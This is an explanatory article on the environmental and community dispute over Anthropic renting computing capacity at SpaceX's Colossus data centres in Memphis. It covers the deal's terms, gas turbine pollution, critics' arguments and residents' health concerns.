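# The dispute over Anthropic's use of Elon Musk's Memphis data centres

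## The deal and the two data centres

Anthropic, a San Francisco company, makes Claude, a family of AI models that customers use as a chat assistant, as a programming tool called Claude Code, or through an interface for software developers. SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, launches rockets and runs the Starlink satellite internet service. In February 2026 it bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which made a rival model, Grok, and owned two very large data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. The AI business is now called SpaceXAI. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all the computing capacity of the older site, Colossus 1. Later that month the deal grew to include part of the newer site, Colossus 2.

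Critics objected within days, more over air pollution and climate than over software. xAI had turned to gas turbines to power its Memphis sites. Local residents and environmental lawyers were contesting the turbines, and those in Mississippi are the subject of a lawsuit. In the critics' view, Anthropic, a company known for caution, had become a customer of a notorious polluter. The climate writer Ketan Joshi made that case at length on 13 May. Judging it requires knowing what Anthropic rented, for how long, and what the turbines emit.

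### What a data centre consumes

A data centre is a building full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. AI data centres rely mainly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that engineers first designed for drawing images but that also suit the arithmetic of AI models. Companies use GPUs to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using vast amounts of data, and then to run the trained model for users, which is called inference. The industry calls the capacity to do both "compute" and measures it by the number of chips or the electric power they draw.

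Power is the rate at which energy is used. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a machine that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour. A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours. Chips with a combined draw of 340 MW would use about 3 terawatt-hours if they ran at full power for a year (8,760 hours). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company filings.

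Most of the megawatt figures in this dispute are Epoch AI's estimates of "IT power", the capacity needed for the computing hardware alone, excluding cooling. Epoch AI estimates a whole site's peak draw by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for operators such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others, unless it has better evidence about the site. At 1.4, 340 MW of IT power would mean a peak of roughly 476 MW for the whole site. Epoch AI reckons that about 80 per cent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The estimates are of the power a site can draw, and actual use is lower when the site is less busy.

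### Gas turbines and what they emit

A data centre can buy electricity from the public grid, or its owner can generate electricity on site. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) calls on-site generation "bring your own power". Its attraction is speed, since a new grid connection of this size can take years. SpaceX's amended prospectus (*S-1/A*), filed in June 2026 before the company sold shares to the public, gives "behind-the-meter power generation", backed by large batteries, as one reason SpaceX can build faster than its rivals.

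The usual machine for the job is a simple-cycle gas turbine, which works much like a jet engine. A compressor draws in and compresses air. Burners mix the air with natural gas and ignite it, and the hot gas expands through rows of blades, which spin a shaft. The shaft drives both the compressor and a generator. The exhaust is still at several hundred degrees when it leaves the last row of blades, and in a simple-cycle turbine all that heat goes up the stack. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine.

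A simple-cycle turbine typically turns between a third and two-fifths of the fuel's heat into electricity, while a modern combined-cycle plant converts well over half. Natural gas gives off about 180 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of heat, so a plant emits about 500 kilograms per megawatt-hour of electricity at 36 per cent efficiency and about 310 at 58 per cent. The simple-cycle turbine burns more fuel, but it can arrive on a trailer and start running within months, whereas a combined-cycle plant takes years to build.

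Nitrogen oxides (NOx) and PM2.5 are two of the three kinds of emission that recur in the argument over Memphis. NOx forms when the heat of a flame makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine. It irritates the lungs, and in sunlight it reacts with other pollutants to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Operators can remove most of the NOx by passing the exhaust over a catalyst with ammonia, so the amount that reaches the neighbours depends heavily on the equipment fitted to the stack. PM2.5 means airborne particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres, about a thirtieth of the width of a human hair. They travel deep into the lungs, and researchers have linked them to heart and lung disease. Turbines emit some of these particles directly, and NOx can form more of them downwind.

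Carbon dioxide equivalent, or CO2e, expresses an amount of any greenhouse gas as the quantity of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, usually over a century. A tonne of methane, the main component of natural gas, counts as about 30 tonnes, so leaks from wells and pipelines matter as well as emissions from burning the gas in a turbine. NOx and PM2.5 harm people who live downwind, so the harm they do depends heavily on where the turbine is, whereas a tonne of CO2e does the same damage wherever it is emitted. An argument that answers the climate complaint can therefore fail to answer the residents' complaint, and vice versa.

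### Colossus 1 and Colossus 2

Colossus 1 stands on Paul R. Lowry Road in Memphis, in a building that once belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), conversion work began in late April 2024, and about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips were running by early September. SpaceX says this first cluster came online in 122 days, and compares that with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW site. The site had about 200,000 chips by February 2025 and added 30,000 of the newer B200 type that July. Epoch AI now estimates its IT power at 340 MW and its capital cost at $12.9 billion. SpaceX still owns the chips, which Anthropic uses.

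Colossus 2 is a separate and much bigger project. Land clearing began next to an existing building in Memphis in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which dates it from satellite pictures. xAI put the project's gas turbines just over the state line, in Mississippi. SpaceX's prospectus uses the name "COLOSSUS II" more broadly, for data centres in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi, that together form one training cluster. SpaceX says the first 110,000 chips there came online in 91 days and a second 110,000 in a further 64, with at least 220,000 more to follow. Epoch AI concluded that this last batch was in place by mid-June 2026. That brought the site to 946 MW of IT power, more than San Diego draws on average, and made it the second-largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's November list. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 1,531 MW early in 2027.

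Chip counts understate the gap in computing power between the sites, because Colossus 2 has newer chips. Epoch AI converts each site's chips into an equivalent number of H100s and gets 276,000 for Colossus 1 and about 1.1 million for Colossus 2. Measured in H100 equivalents, Colossus 2 needs about 30 per cent less electricity than Colossus 1 for the same amount of computing.

The sites also get their electricity from different sources. Epoch AI's satellite pictures of Colossus 1 show three substations, which link the site to the grid, while Colossus 2 relies on the gas turbines in Southaven. The claim that "Anthropic rents a gas-powered data centre" could therefore be true of one site and misleading about the other, and people in the public debate often don't specify which site they mean.

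### The announcement and the first terms

Anthropic was short of computing capacity in the spring of 2026. On the day the deal was announced, MarketWatch's Ji reported in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that the company's annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and that it had been rationing access to Claude with five-hour limits and peak-hour caps. Its core services had recently been available about 99.1 per cent of the time, which would mean almost 80 hours of downtime over a year.

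Anthropic's announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, put the new capacity at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, available "within the month". Effective immediately, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code for its paid plans, stopped reducing those limits at peak hours for Pro and Max subscribers, and raised the limits for developers using its Opus models. It credited the higher limits to the SpaceX deal "along with our other recent compute deals". The companies also raised the longer-term idea of putting several gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit.

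The partnership was odd because Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier in the year. After the announcement, he wrote that he had spent time with Anthropic's staff and that "no one set off my evil detector". He added that he was content to lease Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2.

The deal soon expanded to include Colossus 2. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, said on X that the company would scale up on GB200 chips there through June, mainly to run Claude for subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. On 20 May SpaceX disclosed the price in the first published version of its prospectus. According to the paragraph reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic had signed agreements for capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS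 II" and would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity ramped up. Either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

The total in most press reports follows from those terms. The 35 months at the full rate, from July 2026 to May 2029, come to $43.75 billion. The two ramp-up months add between nothing and $2.5 billion, so the total is between $43.75 billion and $46.25 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives a figure within that range.

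Nobody had promised to pay that much, though. The contracts are not public. When the US securities regulator asked SpaceX in late May whether it had considered filing them, the company replied that they were ordinary business and that the rules did not require it. But the final version of the prospectus, dated 12 June, added that notice could be given only after an initial three months, as the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic and SpaceX*. Adding the 90 days' notice gives about half a year, which fits Musk's description of the deal on X as a "180-day lease", provided he was counting the notice period. On that reading, the firm commitment in June was less than $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline figure. Musk also said that SpaceX had asked for the short term in case it needed the capacity back.

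### How much of Colossus 2?

SpaceX's revised prospectus, as quoted in *SpaceX* by the Substack writer robonomics, put the capacity at approximately 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across both sites. About 220,000 of these are at Colossus 1, which leaves about 105,000 at Colossus 2. Neither company has published a split, so this figure is an inference, but it agrees with other information on record. The first cluster at Colossus 2 has about 110,000 chips, all of the GB200 type that Brown mentioned, and draws about 210 MW. Anthropic's original share of Colossus 2 therefore looks like most or all of that cluster, or roughly a quarter of the 440,000 chips on the site by mid-June. SpaceXAI and the coding-software company Cursor used the rest.

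The share has probably grown since then because the contract has grown. Anthropic filed its own prospectus on 26 October 2026, ahead of its stock-market listing. It described several agreements with SpaceX's AI subsidiary that the two companies had signed and amended between May and October. The table compares the terms in that prospectus with the June terms, using figures and dates that Cape Fear Advisors took from the two filings.

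| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total if the deal runs its course | about $45 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| End of term | May 2029 | "into 2029" |
| First date for giving notice | about August 2026 | January 2027 and March 2027, for two agreements |
| Earliest possible end | early November 2026 | early April and end of May 2027 |

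The increase came in steps. In late September, Reuters reported that a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus put the deal's ceiling at $84.5 billion. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn relayed the report in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. Payments were also rising. In SpaceX's accounts for July to September, an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 per cent of revenue, or about $1.68 billion a month.

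As in June, the headline figure is a maximum. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) noted that the companies can reduce or cancel the spending under certain conditions. Anthropic expected to have all the capacity by December 2026. If it then gave notice on both agreements at the first opportunity, it would pay at most $18.6 billion from December on, or $3.1 billion a month for six months. That is still a much firmer commitment than the one critics were writing about in May, and Anthropic made it after their objections were public.

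It is less clear what the extra money buys. In June Anthropic was paying about $3,850 a month per chip. At that price $3.1 billion would rent some 800,000 chips, but the two sites together held only about 670,000 in mid-June, and SpaceX was using many of those itself. So Anthropic is now either paying more per chip, perhaps for newer ones, or renting capacity that did not exist when the deal began, or both. Neither company has said which, though the answer affects how much of the Southaven turbines' output can fairly be attributed to Anthropic.

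In November Musk said that Anthropic could seek another 10 GW from SpaceX, and that he expected SpaceX to have at least 13 GW of computing capacity online by the end of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). Ten gigawatts is nearly eight times the IT power of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined. The remark deserves some suspicion because Musk is the seller and SpaceX's shareholders have an interest in how long its largest customer stays. A week earlier, Anthropic executives had reportedly told analysts that the company would not extend the deal beyond the middle of 2027, according to a Serbian report, *Musk* (2026). Musk replied at the time that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, but that he expected the opposite to happen.

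## Ketan Joshi's case against the deal

Joshi is a freelance writer and analyst in Oslo who does research and advocacy with climate and energy groups. He spent six years at an Australian wind farm company, first in operations and data analysis and then in communications, and later wrote a book about Australia's energy transition. He avoids generative AI in his own work for ethical and environmental reasons and because he considers it inaccurate. On 13 May 2026, a week after the deal was announced, Joshi argued in *Why Anthropic’s ultra-dirty deal shouldn’t surprise you at all* that it was in character for Anthropic and typical of the industry.

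Joshi thinks progressives and professionals see Claude as the sensible, serious chatbot and Anthropic as the decent company in a bad field. That reputation won Anthropic paying customers in early 2026, during a boycott of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The new customers helped to exhaust Anthropic's computing capacity. The company made up the shortfall at a site that Joshi calls "globally notorious for choking a black community in Memphis", so people who had changed chatbots on principle were now paying for the site.

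Joshi then argues that nobody should have been surprised, since Anthropic had urged the US government in 2025 to set targets for new gas generation and publishes no formal figures for its energy use or emissions. He concludes that the company never cared about climate or air pollution, only about bad publicity. He also writes that Colossus is "the norm, not the exception", and that the deeper problem is the industry's choice to build enormous projects in a hurry. This conclusion is harsher on the industry but slightly easier on Anthropic, because it treats the company's conduct as typical.

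### The QuitGPT connection

A loose coalition of activists started the QuitGPT boycott after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a fundraising group that supports Donald Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The boycott grew at the end of February, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon instead.

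Joshi thinks people wildly exaggerated the difference between the two companies, because Anthropic was happy to supply its services for violence against foreigners. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that Anthropic wanted guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons. Joshi is partly right, because the surveillance guarantee left out other countries' citizens, but the weapons guarantee applied whoever the target was.

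Joshi also writes that the historian Rutger Bregman led the campaign, and that it repeatedly urged people to buy Claude subscriptions. Bregman was certainly a prominent supporter. His appeal in the Irish Examiner, *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, praises Anthropic's refusal at length but asks readers only to "try an alternative". Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* reports that the organisers pointed people towards three competitors, including Claude and Google's Gemini. Bregman or the campaign may have promoted Claude more strongly elsewhere.

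Fortune (2026) reported that by 2 March Claude was the top app in Apple's US store, its free users had risen by more than 60 per cent since the start of the year, and its daily sign-ups had quadrupled. Paid subscriptions more than doubled. But EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*, which cites card data from about 28 million US consumers, also credits new products and viral marketing for the growth. The steepest rise in subscribers ran from late January through February, mostly before OpenAI signed its contract.

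A rough calculation suggests that the boycott explains little of Anthropic's computing shortage. QuitGPT claimed 2.5 million participants, including people who had only made a pledge or shared a post. If all of them had bought Claude's $20-a-month plan, Anthropic would have gained $600 million a year. That is less than 3 per cent of the increase in its annualised revenue between the end of 2025 and early May, which was about $21 billion. Revenue is an imperfect guide to computing use, since subscribers pay a flat fee and free users pay nothing, but the gap is very wide. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported a simpler explanation from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter revenue and usage were growing at a rate of eightyfold a year.

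Joshi says only that the surge was "probably at least partly" behind the usage limits, which is fair. His claim about where subscribers' requests go has stronger support. Anthropic said the new capacity would directly improve service for Pro and Max subscribers, so someone who subscribed during the boycott could well be using chips in Memphis.

### Where Colossus ranks

Joshi uses a database of 1,358 data centre projects, some operating and many only planned, to argue that Colossus is normal. An environmental analyst on the social network Bluesky, whom he doesn't name, compiled it. The last column of the table shows his counts as shares of all the projects in the database.

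| Measure | Projects with a worse figure than Colossus | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas emissions | 184 | 14% |
| PM2.5 pollution | more than 800 | at least 59% |
| Health costs | more than 600 | at least 44% |

The 58 highest-emitting projects, about 4 per cent of the list, account for half of all the emissions. Stratos, a nine-gigawatt project in Box Elder, Utah, is second on the list. Its promoter, the television personality Kevin O'Leary, plans to run it entirely on gas. Joshi writes that Stratos makes xAI's data centres "look like community gardens".

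Joshi used the database's low estimates throughout to be conservative. This makes his totals cautious but not his ranking, because it lowers the figure for Colossus as well as for the projects above it. The bigger weakness is that many of the projects may never be built. Joshi admits this and says that the clear intent to pollute on this scale is what matters. But intentions can change, and The Verge reported that O'Leary has since agreed to halve the size of the Utah project under pressure from residents.

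At least 800 projects emit more fine particles (PM2.5) than Colossus, but perhaps 200 fewer have higher health costs. This is probably because some of those projects have fewer people living downwind, though the health costs may also include other pollutants. Such estimates are imprecise. In an interview with the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the biostatistician Michael Cork put the health damage from a single Virginia site at between $53 million and $99 million a year. With ranges that wide, a project in the middle of the list could easily move a hundred places.

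Other counts support Joshi's main point about the industry. *Gas-Fired Data Centers Could Emit More Greenhouse Gases Than Entire Nations* (Taft, 2026) examined air permit documents for gas projects at 11 US data centre campuses, including xAI's, and found potential emissions of more than 129 million tons a year, or about 12 million per campus. The Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) lists at least 74 planned gas plants for data centres that could emit 662 million tons a year, or about 9 million per plant. These averages are close to the 11.3 million tonnes that Joshi estimates for all of xAI's Memphis-area sites once complete. Both counts cover potential emissions, and the real total will be lower. *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) warned of "phantom projects" that developers are unlikely to build.

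### Can it be both "ultra-dirty" and "far from the worst"?

Joshi's headline calls the deal "ultra-dirty", but he also writes that Colossus 1 is "far from the worst". The two descriptions are broadly consistent on greenhouse gases. Colossus 1 ranks 185th out of 1,358 projects, which puts it in the dirtiest seventh of the list but behind 184 dirtier projects. It probably ranks higher among data centres operating today, because many of the others on the list are only planned.

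Joshi's claim that Colossus is the norm describes where the industry's emissions come from, but not the average data centre. Although most of the emissions on the list come from projects at least as large as Colossus, 86 per cent of the projects emit less, and Joshi himself says that many more data centres have a smaller footprint.

The campaign group Climate Power scored eight leading cloud and AI companies on their on-site gas generation and the carbon intensity of their grids. xAI came out as the biggest polluter and Amazon did best, with 68 points out of 100, according to Trellis' *This tracker ranks AI data center leaders on emissions*. Anthropic had therefore chosen to rent from the large company with the worst record, even if smaller developers were planning worse. By November, Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026) had put Anthropic's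 own air pollution footprint above that of Musk's company.

The PM2.5 ranking is the most awkward part of Joshi's case. He says the site is choking its neighbours, but his own list puts it among the cleanest two-fifths of projects for fine particles. Both claims could be true, because annual tonnage doesn't measure what people nearby breathe, and PM2.5 is only one of the pollutants in turbine exhaust. But the ranking can't show local harm, and doing so would require measurements from Memphis.

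### Solar panels, land and batteries

As the deal began, a small solar plant was being built next to Colossus 1. Paweł Czyżak, a director at the energy think tank Ember, drew attention to it and hoped it might expand. Joshi calculated that at its present capacity of 30 MW, the plant would produce about 0.05 terawatt-hours a year, because night, cloud and low sun cut its output to about a fifth of the maximum. Joshi estimates that Colossus 1 uses about 2.9 terawatt-hours a year, so the plant could supply 1.8 per cent of its electricity, or about 0.3 per cent of the electricity needed for all the planned stages.

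The consumption figure is reasonable, since it is close to what Epoch AI's estimate for the site implies. If the site consumed half as much, the panels would still supply less than 4 per cent of its electricity. But Joshi is wrong to treat the 1.8 per cent as a cut in gas burned. He writes as if Colossus 1 had no grid connection, although the site has three substations, so some of the solar output probably replaces electricity from the grid.

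Joshi quotes the database's estimate that running the site on solar power alone would take between 7,649 and 10,199 acres, or up to about 41 square kilometres, compared with 88 acres of panels now. His own solar calculation implies a smaller area. If 88 acres supply 1.8 per cent of the electricity, supplying all of it would take about 55 times as much land, or some 4,900 acres. The database's estimate is up to twice as high, perhaps because an off-grid site would need spare panels for winter and for losses in storage, but Joshi doesn't give its assumptions. He uses the large area as an argument against the size of the data centre, not against solar power.

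But size alone doesn't explain the emissions. Ten data centres of 34 MW need about as much electricity as one of 340 MW. Smaller sites are easier to connect to the grid, so their owners have less reason to bring in turbines, and splitting up the load avoids concentrating the exhaust in one neighbourhood. The climate benefits, though, only if the smaller sites use cleaner electricity or the industry does less computing overall. Joshi's other explanation, "panic and impatience", seems more accurate, because the turbines' main appeal is speed.

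Joshi also objects to the batteries at Colossus 1, arguing that data centres are "eating up the physical resources of the energy transition" and using them to support gas. The site has 655.2 megawatt-hours of battery storage, which Joshi says is more than each of 34 US states has, and Czyżak says is nearly double what Spain had at the end of 2025. The batteries smooth out sudden swings in demand from AI work, which Joshi says the gas plant is too slow to follow. They could run the chips for just under two hours, so they can't replace a power source. Using batteries this way would set back the transition if each one in Memphis meant one fewer on a public grid, but Joshi offers no evidence that supply is so tight, and large orders can also persuade manufacturers to build more factories.

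### Which Colossus?

When Joshi published his essay, Anthropic had announced a lease only on Colossus 1. Axios had reported that xAI would keep running on Colossus 2, and Joshi himself wrote that the second site would host Grok. Yet much of his evidence about pollution comes from Colossus 2, including the 500 MW of extra gas turbines that xAI appeared to have just installed and that he describes as illegal. A hurried reader could easily conclude that Anthropic was renting those turbines.

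Joshi's most striking comparison also combines the sites. In May he wrote that the existing and planned Colossus data centres will probably cancel out all the emissions that Tesla's electric cars save. A few months earlier, *Musk's fossil data centres are undoing Tesla's climate benefit* had included a weaker comparison as well, which he left out in May. His estimate for the completed data centres, 11.3 million tonnes of CO2e, was 35 per cent of the 32 million tonnes that Tesla claimed its cars, solar panels and batteries avoided in 2024. The stronger comparison uses the analytics firm Greenly's estimate that the true saving in 2023 was between 10.2 and 13.4 million tonnes. Joshi's figure is within that range, so the data centres would cancel out the whole saving at the low end but not at the high end.

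This criticism of Joshi soon became less important. The Mississippi turbines were irrelevant to the deal he was writing about, but a week later the deal also covered Colossus 2, which made them directly relevant.

### Other early critics

Others had objected before Joshi, and some of them were friendlier to the industry. On 7 May Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, called the choice of site "a really bad look" when data centres were already a heated political issue. He also worried about the business risk, because Musk had reserved the right to take back the computing capacity if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, and Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm.

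Willison also quoted Andy Masley, a writer known for rebutting exaggerated claims about data centres, including their water use. Masley said, "I would simply not run my computing out of this specific data center". Masley and Joshi both oppose the deal, but they disagree about the remedy. Anthropic could fix the problem by renting elsewhere if it is specific to this site, but moving would achieve much less if Colossus is the norm.

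The same day, Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic’s SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows*, placed the deal in the context of a wider loss of trust. She had visited several communities facing giant data centres, including Saline Township in Michigan, where the board voted against an OpenAI and Oracle project, the developer sued, and construction began within two months of the vote. She also found conspiracy theories spreading in local Facebook groups, such as a claim that Nvidia was installing "mini AI data centers" outside homes to implant people. Joshi presented his essay as a follow-up to one on infrasound, the low-frequency noise that some people blame for illness near wind farms. He similarly believes such fears mostly take hold where developers have treated a community badly.

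The newsletter Climate Insiders also criticised the deal, and reported that Enduring Planet, a lender to climate start-ups, had publicly dropped Anthropic. Its author wrote that most commentators were confusing the two data centres. He said Colossus 1 now ran on 15 permitted turbines, while the lawsuit concerned 27 unpermitted ones at Colossus 2. He still held Anthropic responsible because it was paying the same operator and adding to Musk's revenue weeks before SpaceX sold shares to the public. That complaint is stronger than Joshi's in one respect, because it applies whichever building the chips are in. The author nevertheless kept using Claude. He had seen no evidence that Gemini was meaningfully cleaner, and thought that with AI tools there were "only degrees of damage".

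## The residents' case: air, water and health around the sites

People in Memphis were campaigning against xAI's gas turbines more than a year before Anthropic rented anything there. They say that a rich company set up power plants without permits beside neighbourhoods where the air was already bad, told nobody beforehand, and left the neighbours to breathe the exhaust. Their complaint has little to do with the climate. Their main allies are the NAACP (a national civil rights organisation), the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC, a non-profit law firm) and a local group called Memphis Community Against Pollution.

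People on both sides confuse different kinds of evidence about the sites' effects. A turbine's specifications show how much it could emit, and air measurements show what people nearby might be breathing. Only health records or health models provide evidence about illness. A clean air sample from one day in June, for instance, doesn't prove that nobody was harmed.

### Reuters' count of the Southaven turbines

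On 14 July 2026 Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* revealed that xAI had installed 59 gas turbines for Colossus 2 without federal clean air permits, at least 57 of them in Mississippi. In January the company had acknowledged 27 turbines. The reporters used emails between xAI's consultants and Mississippi's environmental regulator, obtained through a public records request.

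Reuters could estimate emissions for only about half of the turbines. The emails included manufacturers' emission profiles for 32 turbines, 30 of which were in Southaven. Reuters calculated that those 30 could emit nearly 2,500 short tons of NOx, 4,000 short tons of carbon monoxide and 22 short tons of formaldehyde, a carcinogen, if they ran all year at 80 per cent of capacity, according to Pakistan Today's *xAI turbines near Black communities face permit scrutiny* (2026). (A short ton is about 0.9 tonnes.) A site that could emit more than 100 short tons of NOx a year normally needs a federal permit. The NAACP reached almost the same NOx figure in its lawsuit, 2,508 tons a year from 33 turbines.

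Nicholas Mailloux, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told Reuters that this much NOx would put the site on a par with the country's 25 highest-emitting gas plants. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI because it uses potential emissions for these turbines but actual emissions for the other plants. However, it also leaves out half the turbines, which works in xAI's favour.

Reuters then looked at who lives within five miles. About 46 per cent of residents on the Mississippi side are Black, compared with 33 per cent across the county, and about 94 per cent on the Tennessee side, compared with 52 per cent. The Next Web's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* reports that estimated asthma rates are above the county's level in 27 of the 28 census tracts in that area, as are rates of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting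 narrowing of the airways, in 24.

These health figures support a claim residents often make, that xAI put a new source of lung irritants among people whose lungs were already worse than average. They don't show that the turbines made anyone ill, and Reuters presented them as evidence of an existing problem.

xAI didn't respond to Reuters. Mississippi's regulator repeated its view that portable turbines need no air permit, and neither it nor the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) answered questions about the effects on communities of colour.

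### Boxtown before Colossus

Freed slaves founded Boxtown, the neighbourhood nearest to Colossus 1, after the Civil War. Memphis later annexed it and promised to connect it to city utilities, but many homes still had no running water or sewerage in the 1970s, according to E&E News' *How come I can’t breathe?*. More than 90 per cent of the people in its postcode area are Black, and the median household income is about $36,000. The area also has more than 17 industrial sites that release enough toxic pollution to be on the EPA's national register.

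Some of that history is recent. The Allen coal power station left pits of toxic ash that its owner, the federal Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), began removing only in 2021. Flares at the Valero oil refinery, which stands next to a public park, released toxins in 2021 and 2023, the local news site MLK50 (2025) reported. A plant that sterilised medical equipment gave off cancer-causing ethylene oxide for decades before it closed in 2024.

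Residents already had experience of campaigning. Memphis Community Against Pollution grew out of a campaign that helped to stop an oil pipeline through the area in 2021. KeShaun Pearson leads the group, and his brother Justin represents Boxtown in the state legislature.

Campaigners often say that cancer in south-west Memphis is four times the national average. The figure comes from a 2013 study, so it doesn't reflect pollution from xAI. TIME's August 2025 investigation, *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, calls it the cancer rate, Oil & Gas Watch calls it a cancer risk, and Justin Pearson has said that residents are four times more likely to have cancer. "Risk" is almost certainly the right word. University of Memphis researchers describe residents as far more likely than average Americans to get cancer from industrial air pollution, which causes only a small part of all cancers. A fourfold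 risk from polluted air is serious, but it doesn't mean that four times as many people in Boxtown have cancer.

The asthma figures are more straightforward, although they cover the whole city. A 2024 national ranking that TIME cites put Memphis second for emergency visits for asthma and seventh for asthma deaths. The American Lung Association gave Shelby County, which includes Memphis, an F for ozone in each year from 2022 to 2024. DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, also got an F for ozone in 2026 and, according to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution*, a failing grade for particles. Earthjustice is a non-profit law firm that represents the NAACP against xAI, but the Lung Association assigned the grades.

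### Hearing about it on the news

xAI signed confidentiality agreements in Memphis before it announced Colossus 1 in June 2024, including one with the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, a member of the city council, told TIME that she found out from the news. So did the residents, according to Anthropocene Alliance's *How Memphians are holding xAI accountable* (2026), in which KeShaun Pearson calls the neighbourhood "a sacrifice zone".

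The same thing happened in Southaven. William Jerome, an alderman there, told Scientific American that he signed a confidentiality agreement, his first, a few days before the company revealed its project (*The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*). Krystal Polk owns a house across the road from the turbines, on land her great-great-grandparents bought. When the TVA built a gas plant nearby some years ago, its staff visited several times to explain the plan and hear her family's concerns. Nobody from xAI came to the door, Polk said, but company representatives have repeatedly stopped her relatives near the property to ask what they were doing there. She and her children now carry tax records to prove that the house is theirs.

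More than 300 people attended Mississippi's only public hearing on the permanent plant that will replace the temporary turbines, and every speaker opposed the plant. Local news reports said no one from the permit board attended and nobody from xAI spoke. Tennessee residents had no standing in the permit process, according to The Next Web, although most people who live under the plume are in Tennessee.

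People on both sides of the state line suspect that xAI chose them because they were weak. Angie Davis, whose daughter and granddaughter live next to the turbines, told the Mississippi Free Press that she doubted it would have happened if the people in charge had thought residents could fight back. Musk has said that he was looking for an empty factory because a new building could have taken two years, and that the old Electrolux plant in Memphis already had power lines nearby. Both explanations could be true, because cities put their industrial land in neighbourhoods like Boxtown.

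xAI has said little in reply. It told NBC News' *Up against Musk's Colossus supercomputer, a Memphis neighborhood fights for clean air* that it "works collaboratively" with officials and community leaders, and promised to stay within pollution limits. Jerome defended the company's conduct as legal, but he advised other towns to keep data centres far from houses.

### The air near Colossus 1

xAI had as many as 35 temporary turbines at Colossus 1, with a combined capacity of 421 MW. They could have emitted 1,200 to 2,000 tons of NOx a year, based on manufacturers' data. In April 2025 the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that only 15 were in use. The SELC then commissioned a flight over the site with a thermal camera, and DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* reports that 33 of the 35 were giving off heat. The images are good evidence that the mayor was wrong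 about how many turbines were running, but they don't measure how much pollution the turbines emitted.

Researchers have measured the pollution reaching the neighbours in several ways, and their results appear to conflict. For TIME, Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee used satellite data to compare levels of nitrogen dioxide, one of the NOx gases, before and after June 2024. After adjusting for the weather, they found that the average in South Memphis had risen by 3 per cent, while the peak had risen by 79 per cent next to the data centre and by 9 per cent in Boxtown.

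Campaigners usually quote the 79 per cent figure. Sun argued that peaks matter more than averages because high concentrations are more dangerous, which is reasonable for someone with asthma. But the figure compares the highest hourly readings in each period, so a single unusual hour could account for much of it. The average figure is more reliable, and it is small. Fu and Sun also wrote that the nearby Allen site, where the TVA now burns gas, was running harder and probably contributed to the readings.

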